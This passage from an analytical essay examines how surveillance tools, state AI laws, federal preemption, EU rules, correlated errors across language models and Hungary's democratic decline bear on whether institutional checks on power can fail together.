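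In March 2026 the Trump administration settled litigation over Biden-era pressure on social media companies by agreeing not to coerce them into removing content, according to The Washington Times (2026). That same month its lawyers were opposing Rosado's request for protection.

Apple told Congress in July that it had removed ICE tracking apps because of "agent safety" concerns, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed ICE Tracking Apps Last Year* (2026). Representative Jamie Raskin challenged that account in September, Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*.

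### The licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety supplies cameras to police forces, homeowners' associations and shops. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software records the number plate, the colour and details such as a roof rack. An officer in one town can then search for a car in thousands of others. Flock has said, based on its own research, that its technology helps solve about a tenth of reported crime in the United States, but outside academics have questioned that figure.

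The system also logs each search and the reason the officer typed in, and reporters and campaigners obtained many of these logs. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or for immigration-related reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later examined about 12 million searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. These counts are probably too low, because an officer can type a vague reason.

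By October 2026 so many councils had dropped their Flock camera contracts that *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026) described the total as "exploding". Fort Wayne, Indiana, ended its contract in August by eight votes to none, after weeks of public comment, according to *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract* (Green, 2026). In September the council in Albany, California, turned down a replacement system with fewer cameras as well, so it objected to more than one supplier. Speakers there worried especially about immigration enforcement, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

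Concerns about data privacy decided the vote to drop Flock cameras in Plymouth, Minnesota (Kelley, 2026, *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*). Newburgh, New York, voted to end its Flock contract after months of argument (Guerra, 2026, *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*). Police mistakes also mattered. In *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026), a motoring journalist describes how four police cars boxed him in three months before his city gave up the cameras.

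San Diego was a bigger win for opponents of the cameras. In October a council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the city's Flock contract, according to McWhinney's *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (2026). On 16 November the full council also voted unanimously to cancel. Several members had changed their minds around the time the city learned that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a news report republished by PANA, a local refugee rights group. On 2 December the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on 25 December, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

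News reports are a biased sample of councils' decisions, because reporters rarely cover a council that quietly renews its contract. Flock counted more than 5,000 communities as customers in 2025, so most of its network probably remains. Drivers from San Diego still pass cameras in other towns and in shop car parks. But the campaigners had an advantage over the app developers, because elected councils decide whether to renew camera contracts, whereas Apple's customers had no vote on ICEBlock.

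### Where the state has the advantage

Officials can subpoena a phone company, buy location data from brokers or search a shared camera network. Citizens have to request records and wait, and US federal agencies ended the 2024 fiscal year with a backlog of about 267,000 requests under the Freedom of Information Act. If the data were open to everyone, a stalker could request it as easily as a reporter. In November 2025 a judge in Washington state ruled that pictures from Flock cameras in two towns were public records, though both towns had already switched their cameras off.

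The evidence on legal force is partly anecdotal. Aaron says that after officials warned him he was under investigation, he abandoned an Android version of ICEBlock and changed his travel plans. In a field experiment on road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages, the economist Benjamin Olken measured how much official power adds to watching. When villages knew that government auditors were certain to come, the share of spending that went missing fell by eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money made little difference on average.

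Computing power gives the state less of an advantage with text, since a reporter can also use AI to read a million messages for $23, than with continuous video from thousands of cameras, which costs far more to store and analyse. In 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra money, more than any watchdog could raise. A supplier can refuse to help, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance, but the Pentagon quickly found another supplier. All of this evidence is about budgets and doesn't show how much better the government sees as a result.

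ICEBlock and HKmap Live show how tools for watching the state can depend on app stores. ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so when Apple removed it, people who already had it could keep it but could not get updates or move it to a new phone. HKmap Live, which Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, survived as a website after Apple removed the app in 2019. Apple reported removing 1,474 apps at governments' request in 2022, 1,435 of them in China, though most were games. Such counts might leave out informal requests like Bondi's.

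Because fakes exist, officials can dismiss real footage as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". People who know about fakes will more readily believe that a real recording is one. In September 2025 President Trump suggested that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

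In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about it, but not when people had seen it on video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, before a one-sentence prompt was enough to make a convincing video, so video may now be weaker protection against false denials.

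### Where citizens have the advantage

Cheap tools help most when watchdogs already have the documents. The Californian police files are a good example. Their size is well recorded, but the number of pages doesn't show whether officers behave better because the public can search the files.

Footage can be harder to dismiss when several people film the same event. In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. Officials said he had approached agents with a handgun, but bystanders' videos from several angles showed a phone in his hand. News organisations that compared the videos found that an agent had taken away his gun, which he carried legally, before the shooting. Yet an AI-enhanced still of the scene, in which one agent had no head, spread so widely that a senator displayed it on the Senate floor. This is only one case, but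 it suggests that several independent recordings are more useful as evidence than one AI-enhanced image.

Courts have protected citizens who watch officials more consistently than they have protected the companies that distribute the information those citizens gather. Most federal appeals courts recognise a right to film the police in public, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Rosado and Hodges won every important ruling but still needed nine months to get a permanent order. No one knows how many people stopped filming or deleted an app in the meantime.

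Leaks have exposed programmes that no records request would have found in time. The public learned about Mobile Fortify in June 2025 because 404 Media obtained internal ICE emails. The evidence for leaks is anecdotal, since nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Leaks also depend on staff whom AI may replace. If a police force uses a model to read messages instead of 350 people, there may be only a few engineers who could object to the work and leak it.

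## Do federalism and competing jurisdictions still work as checks?

San Diego's council could cancel its camera contract without the federal government's permission. Because the United States divides power by territory, a city, a state and the federal government can each refuse something the others want. Scholars give different reasons why this protects people. Some stress that governments resist one another, others that residents and firms can leave, and others that many governments can try different rules and learn from the results.

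### Governments that resist one another

Madison's "double security" depends on officials in one government having both the power and the motive to resist another. States need their own laws, taxes and staff, and courts have to stop the federal government from taking these over. State politicians also need something to gain from resisting. *Defending Colorado*, from the Colorado Attorney General's office, lists 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration that Attorney General Phil Weiser had filed or joined by September 2026, though the total doesn't show how many succeeded. Weiser also ran for governor during that time, which is the sort of ambition Madison had in mind.

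States also have leverage because the federal government needs their staff. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. The sheriffs' right to refuse soon mattered less, because in November 1998 the FBI opened a computer system that Congress had planned from the start and that could do the checks without them.

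AI could do the same for work that requires judgement, such as inspecting firms or investigating people. A state that refuses to lend its police to a federal operation loses leverage if federal agents with good software can manage alone. Its power to pass laws and sue is safer because it depends on the courts, not on Washington needing the state's help.

### People and firms that can leave

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout compared towns to shops. Each town offers a package of taxes and services, and people choose among them. He assumed that people know what each town offers, can move freely and do not depend on a job in any particular place. Few people fit this description. Only about one American in 40 moves to another state in a given year.

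The political scientist Barry Weingast's theory of "market-preserving federalism" (1995) explains how competition between local governments can restrain them. In this system, local governments control economic policy inside a common market, and nobody bails them out if they overspend. A town that overtaxes businesses or protects monopolies will lose investment to its neighbours. In eighteenth-century England, new industries grew up in places where the established towns and their guilds could not stop them. Weingast and two colleagues also applied the theory to China after 1978, where provinces competed for investment. So this kind of competition can protect investors even in a country whose citizens cannot vote the government out.

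AI makes it easier for firms to leave a jurisdiction but does much less to help people leave. A company can train a model wherever electricity is cheap and sell it elsewhere. A nurse who dislikes her state's rules may find it hard to move because she has a house, a professional licence and children at school. Moving may not help her anyway, because employers in the next state may use the same hiring software.

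### Many governments that learn from one another

Polycentric governance is rule by many overlapping, partly independent centres of decision. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 to defend American cities' many small authorities, which reformers considered wasteful. Elinor Ostrom tested it in the 1970s by comparing police forces. Small suburban forces generally served residents at least as well as large city departments did in similar neighbourhoods, often for less money. Large shared crime laboratories, however, were more efficient than small ones.

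This kind of learning works only if each government is free to do something different and others can see the results. Someone must also be able to correct a local government that mistreats its own people, a danger Elinor Ostrom called local tyranny.

AI makes it harder to learn from comparing states' policies, because a handful of companies sell the same models in every state. If an Illinois audit makes a model safer, people in Texas get the safer model too, so comparing the two states would not show the audit's effect. The rarest harms are also too serious for trial and error. Comparison works much better for local uses of AI, where researchers can still compare a city that gave up its licence-plate cameras with one that kept them.

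### Do strict rules spread or disappear?

Critics of competition between governments fear a race to the bottom, in which each cuts taxes and standards to attract business. Data centres fit this pattern. More than 30 states exempt them from some sales taxes, and the watchdog Good Jobs First reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing over $100 million a year from these exemptions.

Car emissions standards are the best-known counterexample. Congress lets California seek permission to set stricter standards than the federal ones, and more than a dozen other states have adopted California's. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

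Whether a state's rule spreads depends largely on whether it applies to where companies operate or where they sell. A data centre can avoid a state's taxes by opening elsewhere, but a carmaker cannot avoid California's standards by moving its factory, because they apply to cars sold in California. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a similar California law, which bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Rules on selling or using AI should therefore hold up better than rules on where companies build it, provided the market is too big to abandon. The federal government can still block state rules, as Congress and President Trump did in June 2025 when they cancelled California's permission for its newest car standards.

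### Three state laws

California has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The state's first attempt to regulate the most powerful models, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

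New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the legislature's early version covered cheaper models and required outside evaluations. The final law dropped that requirement and adopted California's threshold, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

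The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, by contrast adds yearly independent audits to the same template. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market. Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the law, pointed out that the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, which could be inadequate.

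The Illinois law also bars the state's cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state imposed this ban even though it did not want the federal government to impose one on Illinois.

These laws support both sides of the argument about the race to the bottom. New York scaled back its law to match California's, while Illinois made its law more ambitious. CSIS concluded that the strictest proposals failed everywhere, while laws close to companies' existing practices succeeded. It also noted that the same few companies, experts and campaigners took part in most of the debates, so there were fewer independent experiments than bills.

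### Washington's attempts to stop the states

Preemption is when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban most state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts. An attempt to attach preemption to that year's defence bill also failed.

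On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). But an executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or a court can. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law later that month.

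In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a state AI law for the first time, after Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its law against algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department argued that the law itself violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. All sides agreed to a pause, and a judge suspended enforcement days later (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). By July, Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The lawsuit probably contributed to the repeal, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 under pressure from local businesses.

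Minnesota fared better. Its law bans AI tools that make realistic nude pictures from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. Neither case has settled how far states may regulate AI.

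Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws in June 2026, this time offering federal rules in exchange. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* showed that the draft's requirements for developers closely followed the state laws. House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, 2026), and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Obernolte and Trahan next introduced the FRONTIER Act, which aimed at a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena,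 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Three federal AI proposals were pending in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

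| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | independent organisations | developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | government staff inside the companies | binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

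Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. None of the proposals is close to becoming law, so for now the main binding rules in the United States are the states' rules, and the White House accord is voluntary.

### The case against fifty rulebooks

Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Companies argue that a patchwork of state rules raises costs, especially for startups, and Trump's order adopted this argument. Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks "don't stop at state lines". A dangerous model released under lax rules in one state can hurt people in all of them.

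Suppose a developer earns a profit of 1,000 a year across the country, or 20 from the average state. Complying with one set of safety rules costs 60, however many states adopt it. One average state cannot make the developer comply, because the developer would lose only 20 by leaving. States that together make up 40% of the market can, because it would lose 400. But if all 50 states adopt those rules and 49 of them each add a different requirement costing 15, the total rises to 60 + 49 × 15 = 795, which is most of the profit.

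The burden therefore comes from differences between laws, and so far the laws on the most powerful models differ little. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, describes the same Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork". Even OpenAI, which prefers federal rules, told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction". A startup that earns 50 a year could not afford to spend 60 on compliance, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts it.

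The industry's argument for a single federal rule is stronger for ordinary uses of AI such as hiring, where state laws differ more and small companies have to follow them. A federal rule might protect people better than a collection of state laws that few employers understand.

Defenders of state laws mostly accept federal rules that set only a minimum. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked senators for binding federal safety standards that states could exceed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework and found that its main requirements rely on testing methods that do not yet exist, so preemption could remove state rules before there was anything to replace them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June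 draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still judged it harmful overall because of its effect on the states.

### European rules as an outside check

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, so Congress cannot preempt it. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, including most leading American companies. A code of practice, written with help from independent experts, describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties.

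The EU AI Act's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers no longer publish how much computing they use. The European code also covers risks that American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

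Europe's AI rules have been less firm than they look on paper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for areas such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but companies and the US government had also been pressing for looser rules. Europeans whose applications an AI system rejects would wait longer for protection.

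Companies can also withhold products from a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. European users lost one product among several, but a smaller market could lose much more. CSIS doubts that American states based their rules on the EU's, because the two developed their rules at the same time and consulted many of the same people. The EU is therefore better seen as a second legislature that Washington cannot overrule than as the source of the state laws.

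### When another country controls the supply

Smaller countries have less choice, because few of them could replace the AI they import. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced rules that would have let about 18 close allies buy American AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, before the caps took effect. Foreign governments could lobby, but they had no vote on either decision.

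On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

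The immediate damage was limited because the models had been out for only three days and customers could return to older ones. An order covering every recent American model would be far worse for a country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on them. Its parliament could still regulate AI companies, but a foreign government would decide whether the country had access to the models.

Controlling a bottleneck does not always protect a small country from foreign pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports to China after years of American pressure. Countries can reduce their exposure by keeping copies of open-weight models and sharing computing power with neighbours, but they would still need imported chips.

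### Which mechanism is working?

Madison's division of power between levels of government is working best at the moment. The federal government has tried through Congress, federal funding and the courts to stop states from regulating AI, but California, New York and Illinois still have their laws. This is strong evidence because the federal government wanted to succeed and had several chances.

There is much less evidence that the states can restrain AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which suggests they did not expect it to stop them from doing anything they badly wanted to do. The law's maximum fine for a first offence is $1 million, less than the smallest company it covers earns in a day. In early December 2026 only California's law was in force.

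Ostrom's mechanism is working in part. Legislators copy one another, and the June draft in Congress copied the states. But Illinois enacted its law six months after California's took effect, too soon for anyone to know whether California's had prevented any harm. For states to learn from one another's laws as well as copy them, they would need published audits and incident reports to compare.

Moving away gives citizens little protection from AI, and firms' ability to move mostly helps them win tax breaks. Residents of towns that reject data centres have done so by voting rather than by leaving.

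The states' success may also be less secure than the 99–1 vote suggests. Senators voted on a ten-year ban that offered little in return. A bill that combined preemption with serious federal safety rules would be harder to oppose, and the June draft had supporters from both parties.

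## Can checks that look independent fail at the same time?

One act of Congress could cancel the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois on the same day, so the three laws aren't independent safeguards. Engineers have a similar problem when they design aircraft and power stations. They add backups so that one broken part won't cause a disaster, but a backup is useless if whatever broke the first part breaks the backup too.

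### The arithmetic of backups

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together because one event affects them all or they all depend on the same thing. When an earthquake cut the Fukushima nuclear plant off from Japan's grid in March 2011, its emergency generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami knocked out all but one of them. The one that kept running was air-cooled, so it didn't need the wrecked seawater pumps, and it stood in a separate building on higher ground.

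Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on the problem to an American reactor safety study of 1975. Engineers now usually put a number on it with the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto standard for safety systems. Suppose there are k checks and each fails with probability p. A share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables every check at once, and the rest are independent. The probability that all the checks fail is about:

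βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

The first term is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and the second is the chance that all k checks fail separately.

Suppose a court, a legislature, a newspaper and a union each fail to stop a given abuse one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases. If a fifth of each one's failures come from a common cause that makes all four fail together, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08⁴, or about 0.02, which is once in 50 cases and 200 times as often.

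| Number of checks | Independent | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.0050 | 0.020 |

When checks can fail from a common cause, going from four checks to eight does almost nothing to reduce the risk that they all fail together. Halving each check's chance of failure halves that risk, while cutting β, the share of failures that come from the common cause, from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces it by about three-quarters. A country with many watchdogs may therefore gain more from finding out what they have in common than from creating another.

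These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured p or β for courts and newspapers. The model also assumes that the shared cause disables every check, although real causes usually spare some. On the other hand, it treats failures as accidents, whereas a politician who wants to escape scrutiny will look for a weakness that the checks share.

The political scientist Martin Landau brought this kind of thinking to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opened with a flight that had a faulty rudder, which the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Administrative reformers wanted to remove duplication to save money. Landau answered that no one could detect errors in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the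 height of folly*, 2021). He saw the overlapping powers of American government as a source of reliability.

Unlike backup parts in a machine, government agencies have aims of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models several agencies that share a task and may disagree with the politician who assigned it. Duplication can help a politician whose agencies don't share her goals. But each agency may also leave the work to the others, so several can do worse than one. Both results assume that each agency makes its own decisions, which is less true if they all consult the same software.

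### When institutions rely on the same models

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy fields planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied firms that rank job applicants. Each firm can do better by switching to an algorithm more accurate than its own staff, but if they all switch, they can end up with worse employees overall because they make the same mistakes about the same people.

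Institutions that check one another could have the same problem. Suppose two inspectorates each miss 10% of unsafe products, independently, so 1% get past both. A new model misses only 8%. Either inspectorate would improve its own record by adopting it, but if both do, 8% of unsafe products get past both because they miss the same ones.

Using different AI models to check one another protects against shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

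Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

Language models sometimes give the same wrong answer because that answer is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how often other models chose the same wrong answer. Their 38 models still shared modestly more errors than chance would explain. On a scale from 0 (no more shared errors than chance) to 1 (the maximum possible), the pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure averaged about 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged about 0.09.

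Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) came closest to measuring the common-cause term. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of the models failed the same 17, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of only about 2.3%. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

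Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, less than the best single model's 91%, even though for 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

Other tests have found less overlap between the errors of stronger models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models made very similar errors, but the errors of the two best, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure, although programs still tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. How much models' errors overlap seems to depend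 heavily on the task. An auditor who wants a second opinion from another company's model should test the two models together on audits, because their scores on other tasks may mislead.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many. They accept a different objection, that one algorithm wastes information that several would have provided. A single system that combined many algorithms could recover that information, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

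Their defence works less well for checks on power than for hiring. Some applicants must be rejected because jobs are limited, but no set number of abuses has to go unnoticed. The lost information matters to an auditor, and a combined system would give anyone who wanted to corrupt the audits a single target.

An outage in a shared AI model can also disable every check that relies on it at once, even if the model makes no mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and took the British channel Sky News off the air. Institutions recovered within days or weeks because people could repair the machines and do some of the work by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models the loss of that ability in financial markets. In the model, once people have lost the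 skill to judge for themselves, moving away from a shared AI becomes harder than adopting it was.

### Other things that checks have in common

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be a common cause of failure, because strikes, desertion and leaks would lose their force together. Votes and court rulings would keep their force longer, but they need people to carry them out. If a government could replace officials who refuse unlawful orders with software that obeys, elections and courts would eventually weaken too.

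A shared source of news and opinion affects almost every check, since voters, jurors, legislators and reporters all rely on what they read. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people get the values they use to govern the economy and the state from culture, so a distorted culture leads to bad politics, which leads to bad regulation. As evidence it cites the effects of social media's recommendation algorithms on political debate and elections. That evidence is more mixed than the argument suggests. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, researchers moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a feed in date order for three months. The change greatly altered what people saw but had no detectable effect on how polarised they were. However, the experiment only briefly tested one feature of two platforms, and it provides little evidence about people who get most of their information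 from one chatbot.

One person or government may also control several checks. This happens in state–firm fusion, but it can also happen while companies and ministries remain separate. In early 2025 Elon Musk controlled a social network, an AI developer and a rocket company that launches American military satellites. He was also advising the president on cutting federal agencies, and the staff who lost their jobs included people at the road-safety regulator that oversees his car company, Tesla. If he had held only one of these roles, the people in the others would have been free to check him. This is probably the easiest common cause of failure to find, because company registers and government contracts record most of it, while no similar record exists of a language model's blind spots.

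Every check that depends on people deliberating could fail if AI makes decisions too fast for them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI makes procurement and investment decisions in microseconds. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve recommendations they cannot understand. Financial markets have already had a smaller version of this problem. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares, though most of the loss was recovered within the hour. Regulators responded by extending the rules that automatically halt trading when prices move too far, rather than trying to match the algorithms' speed.

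Courts use a similar method when they suspend a government order until they can hear the case. Judge Lin took 17 days to do this for Anthropic, which was fast enough because the damage was mostly commercial and the company was large. Speed is therefore most dangerous where nobody can pause or reverse a decision, as with a leaked weapon design or a military strike.

### How Hungary's checks fell

Hungary is a well-documented case of a democracy losing its checks without a coup. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. By 2018 V-Dem's researchers no longer rated the country a democracy.

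| Years | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Constitutional Court | Fidesz took control of choosing judges, limited the court's power over budgets and added four seats |
| 2010 | Broadcasting regulator | Parliament filled a new Media Council with the party's nominees |
| 2011 | Elections | New districts and counting rules favoured the largest party |
| 2012 | Ordinary judges | The government lowered the retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges |
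| 2016–18 | Press | The main opposition newspaper closed, and friendly owners gave more than 400 outlets to one foundation |
| 2017–18 | Universities and charities | New laws drove out a leading university and burdened groups with foreign funding |

The checks fell one after another over eight years, but most of them had the same weakness. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, the country is not a federation, and a two-thirds vote can change the constitution. A party that won a single two-thirds majority could therefore change everything that protected the court, the regulator and the election rules. The early losses also made the later ones easier, because a court that Fidesz had already changed was unlikely to stop a new election law.

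This order is common. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 periods of democratic decline between 1900 and 2021. Oversight by courts, legislatures and other state bodies usually weakened first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. Countries that lost executive oversight, parliamentary investigations or independent election management early typically stopped being democracies. A revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds*, found the same order in 63 episodes. The order is based on averages of experts' ratings, and Hungary fits it only roughly, since Fidesz rewrote the election rules in its second year.

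The last check, the election, worked in April 2026, when Orbán lost to Péter Magyar. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) describes Magyar as a former Fidesz insider who had broken with Orbán two years earlier. With nearly all ballots counted, his party, Tisza, had 53.6% of the vote to Fidesz's 37.8%, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reported a record turnout of 79.5%. Tisza's 138 of 199 seats gave it a two-thirds majority, so Magyar could use the same constitutional weakness that Orbán had exploited.

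It is less dangerous for checks to fail one after another than all at once, because the surviving checks have time to act. In Hungary, a defector had time to build a party while votes still counted. We do not know whether AI would shorten that time, because the episodes in these studies took place before governments had today's AI systems.

### Would people let it happen?

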